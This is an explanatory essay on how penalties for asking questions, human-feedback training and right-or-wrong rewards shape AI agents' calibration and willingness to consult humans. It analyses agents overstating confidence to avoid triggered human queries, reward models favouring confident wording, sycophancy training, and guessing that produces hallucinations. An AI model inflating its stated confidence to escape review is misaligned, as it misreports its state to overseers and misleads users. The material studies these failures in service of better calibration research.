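# How penalizing questions changes the confidence an AI agent states

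## When an agent should ask, and why a penalty can make it ask less

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions such as editing code, placing orders or replying to customers. Many agents can also make a query, which is a request for a human's answer or permission, before they act. Queries prevent mistakes, but they take up the time of the person answering, who may be watching several agents at once. Developers therefore often train or instruct agents to ask less. One training method is a query penalty, an amount subtracted from the agent's reward each time it makes or triggers a query.

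If a penalty reduces the number of questions an agent asks, the agent may have learned to do the work, become more willing to gamble, or only learned to sound sure. Telling these explanations apart requires three quantities. The success rate is how often the agent is right when it acts alone on a given kind of task. The internal estimate is the agent's own probability of being right, measured without relying on what the agent states, for example from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The stated confidence is the probability the agent reports, in numbers or in words like "almost certain". These can differ. For example, an agent can succeed 60% of the time, have an internal estimate of 70% and state 90% confidence.

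### The asking rule

Let a wrong action cost c_w and a query cost c_l, and assume for now that the human is always right. An agent with probability p of being right expects to lose (1 − p) × c_w by acting and c_l by asking. Asking is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost for an agent whose estimates are accurate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs twice as much as a query, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 if an error costs four times as much, and to 0.95 if it costs twenty times as much. An actual agent's asking threshold is the confidence below which it asks in practice, and this can be far from the level the costs justify.

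An older name for the quantity (1 − p) × c_w is the expected value of perfect information, the most that a flawless answer could save. People seem to respond to something like it when deciding whether to ask. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined being given instructions such as fetching a pot from a kitchen cabinet and rated how likely they were to ask which cabinet. Ratings rose sharply when there were two cabinets instead of one, but a third added almost nothing. Ratings also rose, though by less, when a mistake would be worse, such as taking a sledgehammer to the wrong door.

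If the human is right with probability q, asking has an expected penalty of c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, and the agent should ask when p < q − c_l/c_w. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this rule for a small model that hands work to a larger one, and *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate models that can consult an expert. If errors are penalized four times as heavily as queries, the threshold is 0.75 when the human is always right and 0.65 when q = 0.9. At the same ratio, the agent should never ask if q is below 0.25. The formula uses the same q for every task, which tends to overstate the human's accuracy on the questions the agent finds hard, since those are often hard for people too.

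*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) analyzes a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. The robot can ask a stand-in human, who names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one carries 10 more, and asking a question adds 3. With these values, the robot should ask when its confidence in its diagnosis is below 0.588. With a perfect helper, the threshold would be 0.70. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, its expected penalty is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the expected penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The threshold drops sharply as the penalty for a question rises, from 0.82 at a penalty of 1 to 0.24 at 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

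### Scoring confidence

The rule depends on p, which the agent can only estimate. An agent is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose an agent gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

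The Brier score can be computed for a single answer. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. For example, a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 on a right answer and 0.81 on a wrong one.

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasts so that the expected reward is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief. One such rule gives a reward of 1 minus the Brier score. A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a Brier score of 0.24 if it reports 0.6, and 0.2625 if it reports 0.75. In general, misreporting raises the expected Brier score by the square of the distance between the report and the true belief. Many reasonable-looking rewards lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of its square, the same forecaster expects to lose 0.6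 − 0.2r for a report of r, so it does best to report 1, claiming certainty.

### Ten tasks and a surcharge

An agent has ten tasks, with a 0.9 chance of success on five of them and a 0.6 chance on the other five. An error adds 4 to its loss, a question adds 1, and the human is always right, so the threshold for acting without asking is 0.75. The agent acts on the easier five, for an expected loss of 5 × 0.1 × 4 = 2, and asks about the harder five, for a loss of 5. The total expected loss is 7.

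Now the developer adds a training penalty of 1 per query. The loss from each query in training rises to 2, the threshold falls to 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and the agent asks nothing. The loss on the easier tasks is still 2, but the loss on the harder ones is now 5 × 0.4 × 4 = 8, for a total of 10. The agent did well by the training measure, because asking about the harder tasks would have raised its total there to 12. But the people who rely on it are worse off by 3, since their total loss was 7 before the penalty.

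To choose well when to ask, an agent needs a penalty equal to the real cost of human time. With no penalty, an agent that minimizes its own costs would ask about all ten tasks, and the true cost would again be 10. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, with separate costs for interrupting the person, for the time an answer takes and for every period in which a task stays unfinished. The paper shows that nobody can rank the waiting questions correctly by looking at each task on its own, because answering one delays the others. The right penalty therefore depends on the queue, and a fixed penalty will be too high when few questions are waiting and too low when many are.

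### Four ways to ask less

The surcharge example assumed that the agent still judged its chances accurately but became more willing to take risks. That is one of four changes that would stop the agent from asking any questions in the example. The table gives the values for the five harder tasks, and its last column gives the true cost of all ten tasks.

| What changed | Success rate | Internal estimate | Stated confidence | Asking threshold | True cost |
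|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no surcharge) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 7 |
| The agent became more competent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 6 |
| The asking threshold fell | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Stated confidence rose above the internal estimate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 10 |
| The internal estimate became inflated | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 10 |

Of the four changes, only greater competence leaves anyone better off. The other three produce what *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) calls missed support, where an agent acts alone even though help would have improved the result. Here, missed support means two expected errors that a question would have prevented.

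The three harmful changes leave different traces in the log. An agent with a lower threshold still states 0.6 on the harder tasks, so a supervisor who reads the log can see that it went ahead despite its doubt. If the agent states 0.75 instead, the log shows no sign of doubt, and the supervisor can detect the problem only by checking outcomes. If the true success rate is 0.6, it takes a bit over forty graded outcomes before the gap exceeds two standard errors.

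The effect of penalizing queries depends on whether they are chosen or triggered. The agent itself decides when to make a chosen query, while a triggered query goes to a human under an outside rule whenever the agent's stated confidence is below a set level. If queries are chosen, a penalized agent can simply stop asking, and it gains nothing further by misreporting its confidence.

With triggered queries, whoever runs the system sets the confidence threshold, so the agent can't change it. But the agent can still avoid a query by overstating its confidence. If the threshold is 0.75 and the extra penalty on questions still applies, an agent that is 0.6 confident on a harder task loses 2 by saying so. If it states 0.75 instead, it avoids the query and expects to lose 1.6 through errors. The overstatement saves the agent 0.4 per task in training and leaves its users 0.6 worse off. The developer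 meant the penalty to account for the use of human attention, but it now penalizes the agent for admitting doubt.

An outside rule can decide when an agent should ask without using the agent's stated confidence. Pathak and Krishna's preferred rule uses the robot's accuracy on each type of failure, measured in a separate set of trials, and has the robot ask whenever that accuracy is below the threshold. They recommend it because the confidence stated by the six models they tested gave almost no indication of whether a diagnosis was right. An agent gains nothing by overstating its confidence under such a rule, but accuracy has to be measured for sufficiently narrow categories of task. In the ten-task example, accuracy pooled across all the tasks would be 0.75, exactly at the threshold, so the rule would never have the agent ask.

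### Telling them apart

Accuracy on the cases the agent did not ask about can fall after the added penalty even if the agent has improved, because those cases now include harder tasks. Before the penalty is added, they are the five easier tasks, with 90% expected accuracy. Afterwards they are all ten, and expected accuracy is 75% if the agent has learned nothing and 85% if its success rate on the harder tasks has risen to 0.8. To measure improvement on the same tasks, a tester can switch off the option to ask and have the agent attempt the harder five before and after training. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the agent has become more competent, but if it stays at 60%, something else made the agent ask less.

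A researcher cannot tell from an agent's choices alone whether it overestimates its chances of success or has a lower threshold for asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that an agent which overestimates its chances by a fixed amount μ makes the same choices as an accurate agent whose threshold is lower by μ. For example, an agent that adds 0.15 to every estimate and asks below 0.75 asks about the same tasks as an accurate agent that asks below 0.60. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to measure confidence separately from the decision to ask.

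In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied a choice closely related to asking, whether to answer a question or abstain. They first required models to answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option. They then offered the same questions with an option to abstain. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

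They also manipulated confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, by adding to its internal activations a pattern that separates confident trials from unconfident ones. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards doubt and 7.0% under the strongest push towards confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% and 53.7% respectively, so it gave about 14 wrong answers per hundred questions in the first condition and 43 in the second, although it had learned nothing in between. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to the shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how confidence led to abstention, so a single intervention moved both the confidence estimate and the threshold for abstaining. A query penalty might well move both too.

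All of this relies on a proxy for the internal estimate. Raw token probabilities are often badly calibrated, and Kumaran and colleagues rescaled theirs to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. Repeating that rescaling after penalty training will largely remove the inflation being measured, so the scale has to be fitted to the model before that training. The other common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that probes had a much lower ECE than the confidence their forecasting model stated. But a probe may not measure the agent's own estimate, because it may pick up information that the agent has but does not use.

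ECE can also miss a problem. If the agent states 0.75 on all ten tasks, its ECE is zero because it is right 75% of the time on average, but under a 0.75 rule it never asks. Its Brier score is worse, at 0.1875 compared with 0.165 for honest reports. More generally, Shaikh says that a large ECE proves there is a problem, but a small one does not rule it out. Shaikh adds that the excess in Brier score is an upper bound on the loss from wrong decisions about asking.

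There is decent evidence that a model's stated confidence can differ from its internal estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode their accuracy and their stated confidence along nearly perpendicular directions in their activations. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with answer probabilities in 30 models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual questions. Models tuned to follow instructions had an ECE of 0.287 on their stated confidence, against 0.191 for their base models. None of these models had been penalized for asking questions. Such a gap is therefore weak evidence that a query penalty affected an agent's stated confidence, unless someone measured the same gap before the penalty began.

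## Human feedback training and the loss of calibration

Ordinary training can raise a model's confidence above its success rate even without a penalty for asking questions. Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Like that penalty, RLHF can reward a model for things other than reporting its confidence accurately.

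### The GPT-4 result

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem prominent with a pair of graphs. OpenAI used part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the options A to D. It then checked how often options with a given probability were right. The ECE, the average gap between probability and accuracy, was 0.7 percentage points for the pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, and 7.4 points for the model after post-training, which included RLHF. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so the model had become less calibrated without losing knowledge.

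Probabilities with an ECE of 0.074 are still fairly informative. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical licensing questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% at a similar probability. However, this compares two generations of model and doesn't measure the effect of post-training.

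OpenAI's graphs can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of post-training either. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer by comparing three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The first was only pretrained. The second was also trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the third was then further trained on pairs of answers ranked by preference (direct preference optimization, or DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

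The paper attributes the loss of calibration to preference training's lack of a proper scoring rule. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use one, penalizing the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Preference training in its standard form maximizes reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best policy under that objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to one answer and 0.4 to another, the first earns 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1. The odds of the first answer rise from 1.5 to about 11, and its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.92, although the model has learned nothing new about which answer is right.

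If training only sharpens the probabilities in this way, flattening them should undo much of the damage. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had tried this on an RLHF model the year before, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They used temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of every probability by a constant T and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With T = 2.5, a split of 0.95 to 0.05 between two options becomes 0.76 to 0.24. The model had looked very miscalibrated, but this one value of T largely fixed the problem on three tests. They called it a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair.

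Later work suggests that a single temperature is often too crude. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that the shift in calibration after RLHF varies, so they predict a separate temperature for each token (a word or part of a word). They report 10 to 50% better calibration than earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) still uses a preference-trained model as its uncalibrated baseline.

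### How a taste for confidence gets into a model

The reward has to depend on an answer's wording to explain why a model would write "I'm certain". Sharpened probabilities don't explain this. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. If people tend to choose the more confident answer, the reward model learns to give confident wording a higher score. Developers then train the language model to raise that score. Getting more answers right raises it but is hard. The model can also raise it by dropping its hedges, which it can do on every question, so its stated confidence rises whether or not its accuracy does.

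In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues looked for this preference in the datasets developers use for such training and found that human annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty. They identify RLHF as a key contributor to models' overconfidence. In their 2023 tests of nine language models, 47% of the answers the models marked as certain were wrong.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models directly, using about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is known to be better. They added a prompt asking for confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to the answers. In some comparisons the two answers were identical except for the score. The table gives results for ArmoRM, a reward model, and for Tulu 2 DPO, a language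 model whose probabilities imply a reward.

| Preference tested | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answer over better one, no confidence scores | 8% | 25% |
| Worse answer with high confidence over better one with low | 59% | 36% |
| High confidence over low, both attached to the better answer | 97% | 60% |
| High confidence over low, both attached to the worse answer | 87% | 59% |

A good reward model would also prefer high confidence on the better answer, so the 97% figure is not a flaw. The flaw shows in the 87% figure, where ArmoRM rewarded confidence in an answer that it would usually have ranked below the alternative. This bias was much weaker in Tulu 2 DPO, so its strength depends heavily on the model.

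The evidence from Leng and colleagues that such a bias gets into the trained model is mixed. They measured ECE on stated confidence in 24 conditions (two models, six sets of questions, and answers with or without written reasoning). After ordinary RLHF, ECE was higher than after supervised fine-tuning in 11 conditions and lower in 13, although their summary says that RLHF made calibration worse. The effect is clearer in a variant where a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the biased reward model scored the stated number too. ECE then rose in 9 of 12 conditions for Llama 3 8B, but in only 6 of 12 for Mistral-7B.

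The effect was strong for Llama on professional knowledge questions with written reasoning. Accuracy was 42.4% before RLHF and 43.2% after the variant with confidence requests, but ECE rose from 0.464 to 0.550. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, so it rose from 89% to 98%. After ordinary RLHF, without the confidence requests, that sum was still 89%.

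The best evidence that the reward model was responsible comes from replacing it. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models to score high confidence higher on better answers and low confidence higher on worse ones, then repeated RLHF on the same prompts. ECE was lower than with the original reward model in all 24 conditions. It was still 0.433 on the professional knowledge questions, so the correction removed only part of the overconfidence, some of which was present before RLHF.

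### Rewarding a model for agreeing

Raters may also reward a model for agreeing with them. Sycophancy is the resulting tendency to endorse a user's beliefs, even false ones. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy would damage calibration in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

Sahoo compared the original model with two fine-tuned versions. The control version learned from 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. The other version got the same questions, but each prompt suggested a wrong answer and invited the model to agree. It earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting the user and earned 0.2 for anything in between, such as a hedge. It also earned up to 0.5 for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". Training ran for 750 steps. Sahoo then gave all three versions 1,000 MMLU questions from five subjects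 and used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| Trained to agree | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.042 |

Expected calibration error was 0.006 higher in the sycophantic version than in the original. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 38% of the time if the training had no effect. The comparison with the control gave a similar figure, 41%. Sahoo acknowledges that neither difference is significant and estimates that detecting an effect of this size would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. Sahoo thinks stronger training would lead to the "collapse" in the paper's title, but the experiment did not find one.

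The last column shows ECE after matrix scaling, a more flexible version of temperature scaling that can also change which option ranks first. Sahoo fitted it to 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800. Because the sycophantic version still had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the control, Sahoo concludes that the reward left damage that the scaling couldn't remove. I don't think the numbers support this. The original model, which had no sycophancy training, had a higher ECE than both, at 0.060, and the order of the two fine-tuned versions reversed when Sahoo fitted the scaling to only 50 questions.

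The experiment might have missed a real effect for three reasons. First, the model resisted the training signal, since even before training it corrected the suggested answer in two of three sampled prompts. Second, Sahoo describes the original model as instruction-tuned, so it may already have lost some calibration in earlier post-training. Third, the training rewarded confident words, while the test measured the probabilities of A to D. A model could have learned to write "definitely" far more often without any change in those probabilities.

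Evidence on the newest models is scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports or model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They say that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, but their source is the GPT-4 report. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) takes a similar view and adds that step-by-step reasoning can also disturb calibration. Current models often reason at length before they answer, so human feedback may not be the cause when one of them is overconfident. The comparison of 30 models in the previous section is newer evidence. Instruction-tuned versions had a higher ECE on stated confidence than their base models, but the comparison doesn't isolate human feedback from other parts of post-training.

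### Is the estimate damaged, or only its expression?

RLHF changes what a model's output probabilities mean, so the GPT-4 result does not necessarily show that it damages the model's internal estimate, even though OpenAI measured probabilities and not words. In a pretrained model, the probability of "B" is a prediction about what text comes next, but after reinforcement learning it is closer to the rate at which the model would choose B. A model that is 60% sure of B and earns reward for right answers should choose B every time. Its output probability would then be near 1 even if its estimate was still 0.6.

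The temperature result of Kadavath and colleagues fits this reading. The temperature is the same for every question, so it contains no information about which questions are hard. If adjusting it restores calibration, the model must still have been distinguishing questions it was likely to get right from those it wasn't. It is unclear how well this holds for the heavier reinforcement learning of later years, as they warned.

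Stated confidence can stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama answering without written reasoning, AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.61 across the six sets of questions before RLHF, and from 0.50 to 0.52 after training with confidence requests. On grade-school math problems, the model was right 10.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.895. These add up to 1, as they would if it claimed full confidence in every answer. Rescaling cannot repair confidence like that, because right and wrong answers get the same number. Even before RLHF, though, the model's confidence distinguished them only weakly.

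Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that in instruction-tuned models, stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities. This makes sense if training has turned the probabilities into choice rates while the model can still describe its doubt when asked. The probes in the previous section also suggest that a model can retain information it doesn't express, since they recovered better-calibrated estimates from a model's activations than the model stated.

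I think RLHF is more likely to distort the confidence a model states than its underlying estimate, but none of these experiments followed probes, output probabilities and stated confidence through RLHF in the same model. The difference affects how the problem can be fixed. A developer with access to a model's probabilities can often recalibrate them with a few hundred graded answers, as Sahoo did. That isn't possible for a user who sees only the text, or for a rule that sends work to a human whenever the agent states low confidence.

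### Is a hedge a kind of query?

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Port Vila" can have much the same effect as asking the user a question. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. After a hedge, about 90% chose to look it up. After either a claim of certainty or a plain statement, nearly 90% chose to rely on it. Hedges therefore usually left people to find the answer themselves, and a rater who marks down a hedge penalizes the model for this.

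Raters who miss errors make that penalty worse. Suppose a rater gives 1 point to a confident answer, −1 if they notice that it is wrong, and 0.5 to any hedged answer. If the rater catches every error, a confident answer has an expected score of 1 − 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is correct, and the model does better by hedging when p is below 0.75. If the rater catches half the errors, hedging scores higher only when p is below 0.5, and if they catch a quarter, it never does. The added penalty in the previous section worked the same way, except that here the expected penalty for a mistake fell while the score for hedging stayed the same.

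The comparison is closest for triggered queries, where the stated confidence decides whether a person gets involved. A hedge then both reports doubt and requests help, so a model can avoid the penalty for asking only by changing the confidence it states. Leng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since overconfidence grew most clearly when the reward model scored the stated confidence itself.

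There is also good reason to doubt the comparison. An agent rewarded for finishing the task correctly benefits from the answers to its questions, so it has a reason to keep asking even when each question is penalized. In the RLHF experiments, nobody replied to a hedge with the right answer, so the model was penalized for hedging and gained nothing from it. An equal penalty on questions might therefore distort confidence less.

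Raters can also have good reasons to dislike a hedge, since some hedges carry no information because the model attaches them to everything. OpenAI lists excessive hedging among the faults a model can show after RLHF, so human feedback doesn't always push towards boldness. A developer who sets a query penalty knows its size and what triggers it, whereas a rater's dislike of hedges is mixed with judgments of length, tone and correctness.

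These experiments make it plausible that a query penalty could raise stated confidence without improving accuracy, but they can't show how large the increase would be. They included no queries, no penalty for asking and no human answers that could make asking worthwhile.

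## Right-or-wrong rewards, and paying for accurate confidence

Human raters can favor confident wording. A program that compares answers with a known solution avoids this bias, but it rewards guessing if it grades answers only as right or wrong.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know", so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. On 100 four-option questions about which the model knows nothing, guessing scores about 25 points instead of 0, but it also produces about 75 wrong answers.

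Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this calculation to explain why models still state plausible falsehoods despite much work to prevent them. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so under right-or-wrong grading a guess scores higher on average than "I don't know", which scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which grades a model's repairs to real software by whether they pass tests. Such grading also gives no credit for a request for clarification, so it works like a query penalty of size p, because an agent that asks gives up its chance of guessing right.

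They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold, and stating this rule in the question. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is above t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so the expected score from answering is 0.2 for a model that is 80% likely to be right and −0.6 for one that is 60% likely.

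Models respond to such rules, but not enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 short factual questions to four models released in 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

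The same experiment shows why a developer might reject an improvement. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, which looks like a loss on an ordinary leaderboard. But with 1 point off for each error, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that its error rate fell from about 44% to 14%.

Leo Gao had made what looks like the opposite argument in a 2021 forum post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning trains a model to imitate human demonstrations. A human who knows more than the model asks fewer questions than the model should, so a model that copies the human asks too few. It then guesses the missing information and acts as though it had observed what it guessed. Gao argued that reinforcement learning counteracts this, because an agent that is consistently overconfident or underconfident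 earns less reward. Gao added that a reward that fails to capture what the developer cares about causes other problems.

Gao's argument holds when misjudging its chances of success leads the agent to choose a worse action. In the ten-task example, an agent that overestimates its chances on the harder tasks acts and loses 1.6 on each, when it would have lost 1 by asking. The argument fails under right-or-wrong grading, because answering is the best choice at any confidence and a mistaken estimate doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Even with a penalty for errors, a single fixed threshold corrects the estimate only coarsely. If the agent should ask below 0.75, it earns the same reward whether it estimates its chances at 0.1 or 0.6, because it asks in both cases.

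### What RLVR does to confidence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using right-or-wrong grading. A program checks the model's final answer, and the reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. Developers use RLVR to improve models' reasoning in subjects such as math and programming. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average reward more likely.

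The guessing calculation explains why a model trained this way would answer instead of abstaining, but not why it would claim to be sure. RLVR gives an answer the same reward whatever confidence the model states, so any rise in stated confidence is a side effect.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, offer an explanation for the rise in output probabilities. They prove that a model can maximize its expected reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response, and conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence inevitable. The proof supports only the weaker claim that the reward does nothing to stop a drift towards certainty, because a model that spreads its probability over many correct responses gets the same expected reward.

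Three groups measured the effects of RLVR on open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math problems. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three sizes of Qwen3 on commonsense questions and judging whether content was safe. The table compares models before and after RLVR.

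| Study and test | Confidence measured | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Stated | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other tests | Stated | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Ma and colleagues, five math tests | Stated | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Ma and colleagues, five math tests | Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 |
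| Yaldiz and colleagues, CommonsenseQA, 8B model | Probability of chosen option | 80.5% → 83.8% | 0.168 → 0.148 |

ECE fell wherever accuracy rose substantially, even though RLVR is commonly said to ruin calibration. But a model that claims to be certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, so its ECE falls whenever it gets more answers right. This seems to be what happened in the experiment by Damani and colleagues. After RLVR, the model's error rates were 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other tests, and its ECE matched both. Its stated confidence also no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.50).

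Stated confidence was most clearly inflated on the six other tests. The original model's average stated confidence was at most about 93%, since the average can't exceed accuracy plus ECE. RLVR raised the average to nearly 100%, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point.

Ma and colleagues found a similar loss of information in stated confidence, whose AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.53. Their evidence that RLVR makes overconfidence worse depends on which confidence they measured. They used a variant of ECE that counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. (By the paper's formula this measure can't exceed ECE, yet some reported values do, so the researchers may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident groups alone.)

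Yaldiz and colleagues also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to produce the correct option directly. They used three models and four tests, which gave twelve comparisons. RLVR reduced ECE in all twelve, but supervised fine-tuning reduced it more. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.299 before training, 0.244 after RLVR and 0.074 after supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy was higher after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning in eleven of the twelve comparisons, including this one (73.7% against 68.6%).

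To find out why RLVR didn't fix the models' existing overconfidence, the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the models before fine-tuning. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and task, the model gave its final choice a probability above 0.99. The researchers attribute this to the model settling on an answer in its reasoning before it writes the letter, so the letter's probability mostly reflects how reliably the model copies its own conclusion. Reinforcement learning favors some of the model's responses over others, and hardly any of these responses had a moderate probability that it could favor.

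This weakens the comparison between the two training methods, because the supervised models answered without reasoning. Some of their better calibration may come from the lack of reasoning rather than from the training objective. It also means the probability of the final answer is a poor proxy for the internal estimate of any model that reasons first.

### Adding a Brier term

Damani and colleagues proposed making the reward depend on the confidence the model states. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

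R = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)².

The second part is zero when q = p, so for any given answer the model scores highest on average by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining part, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model that is right 60% of the time has an expected score of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.27 if it states 90%.

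The point for correctness is essential. With the Brier term alone, the honest model in this example has an expected reward of −0.24. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Adding the point for correctness raises the expected reward for the honest attempt to 0.36, while the wrong answer still gets 0.

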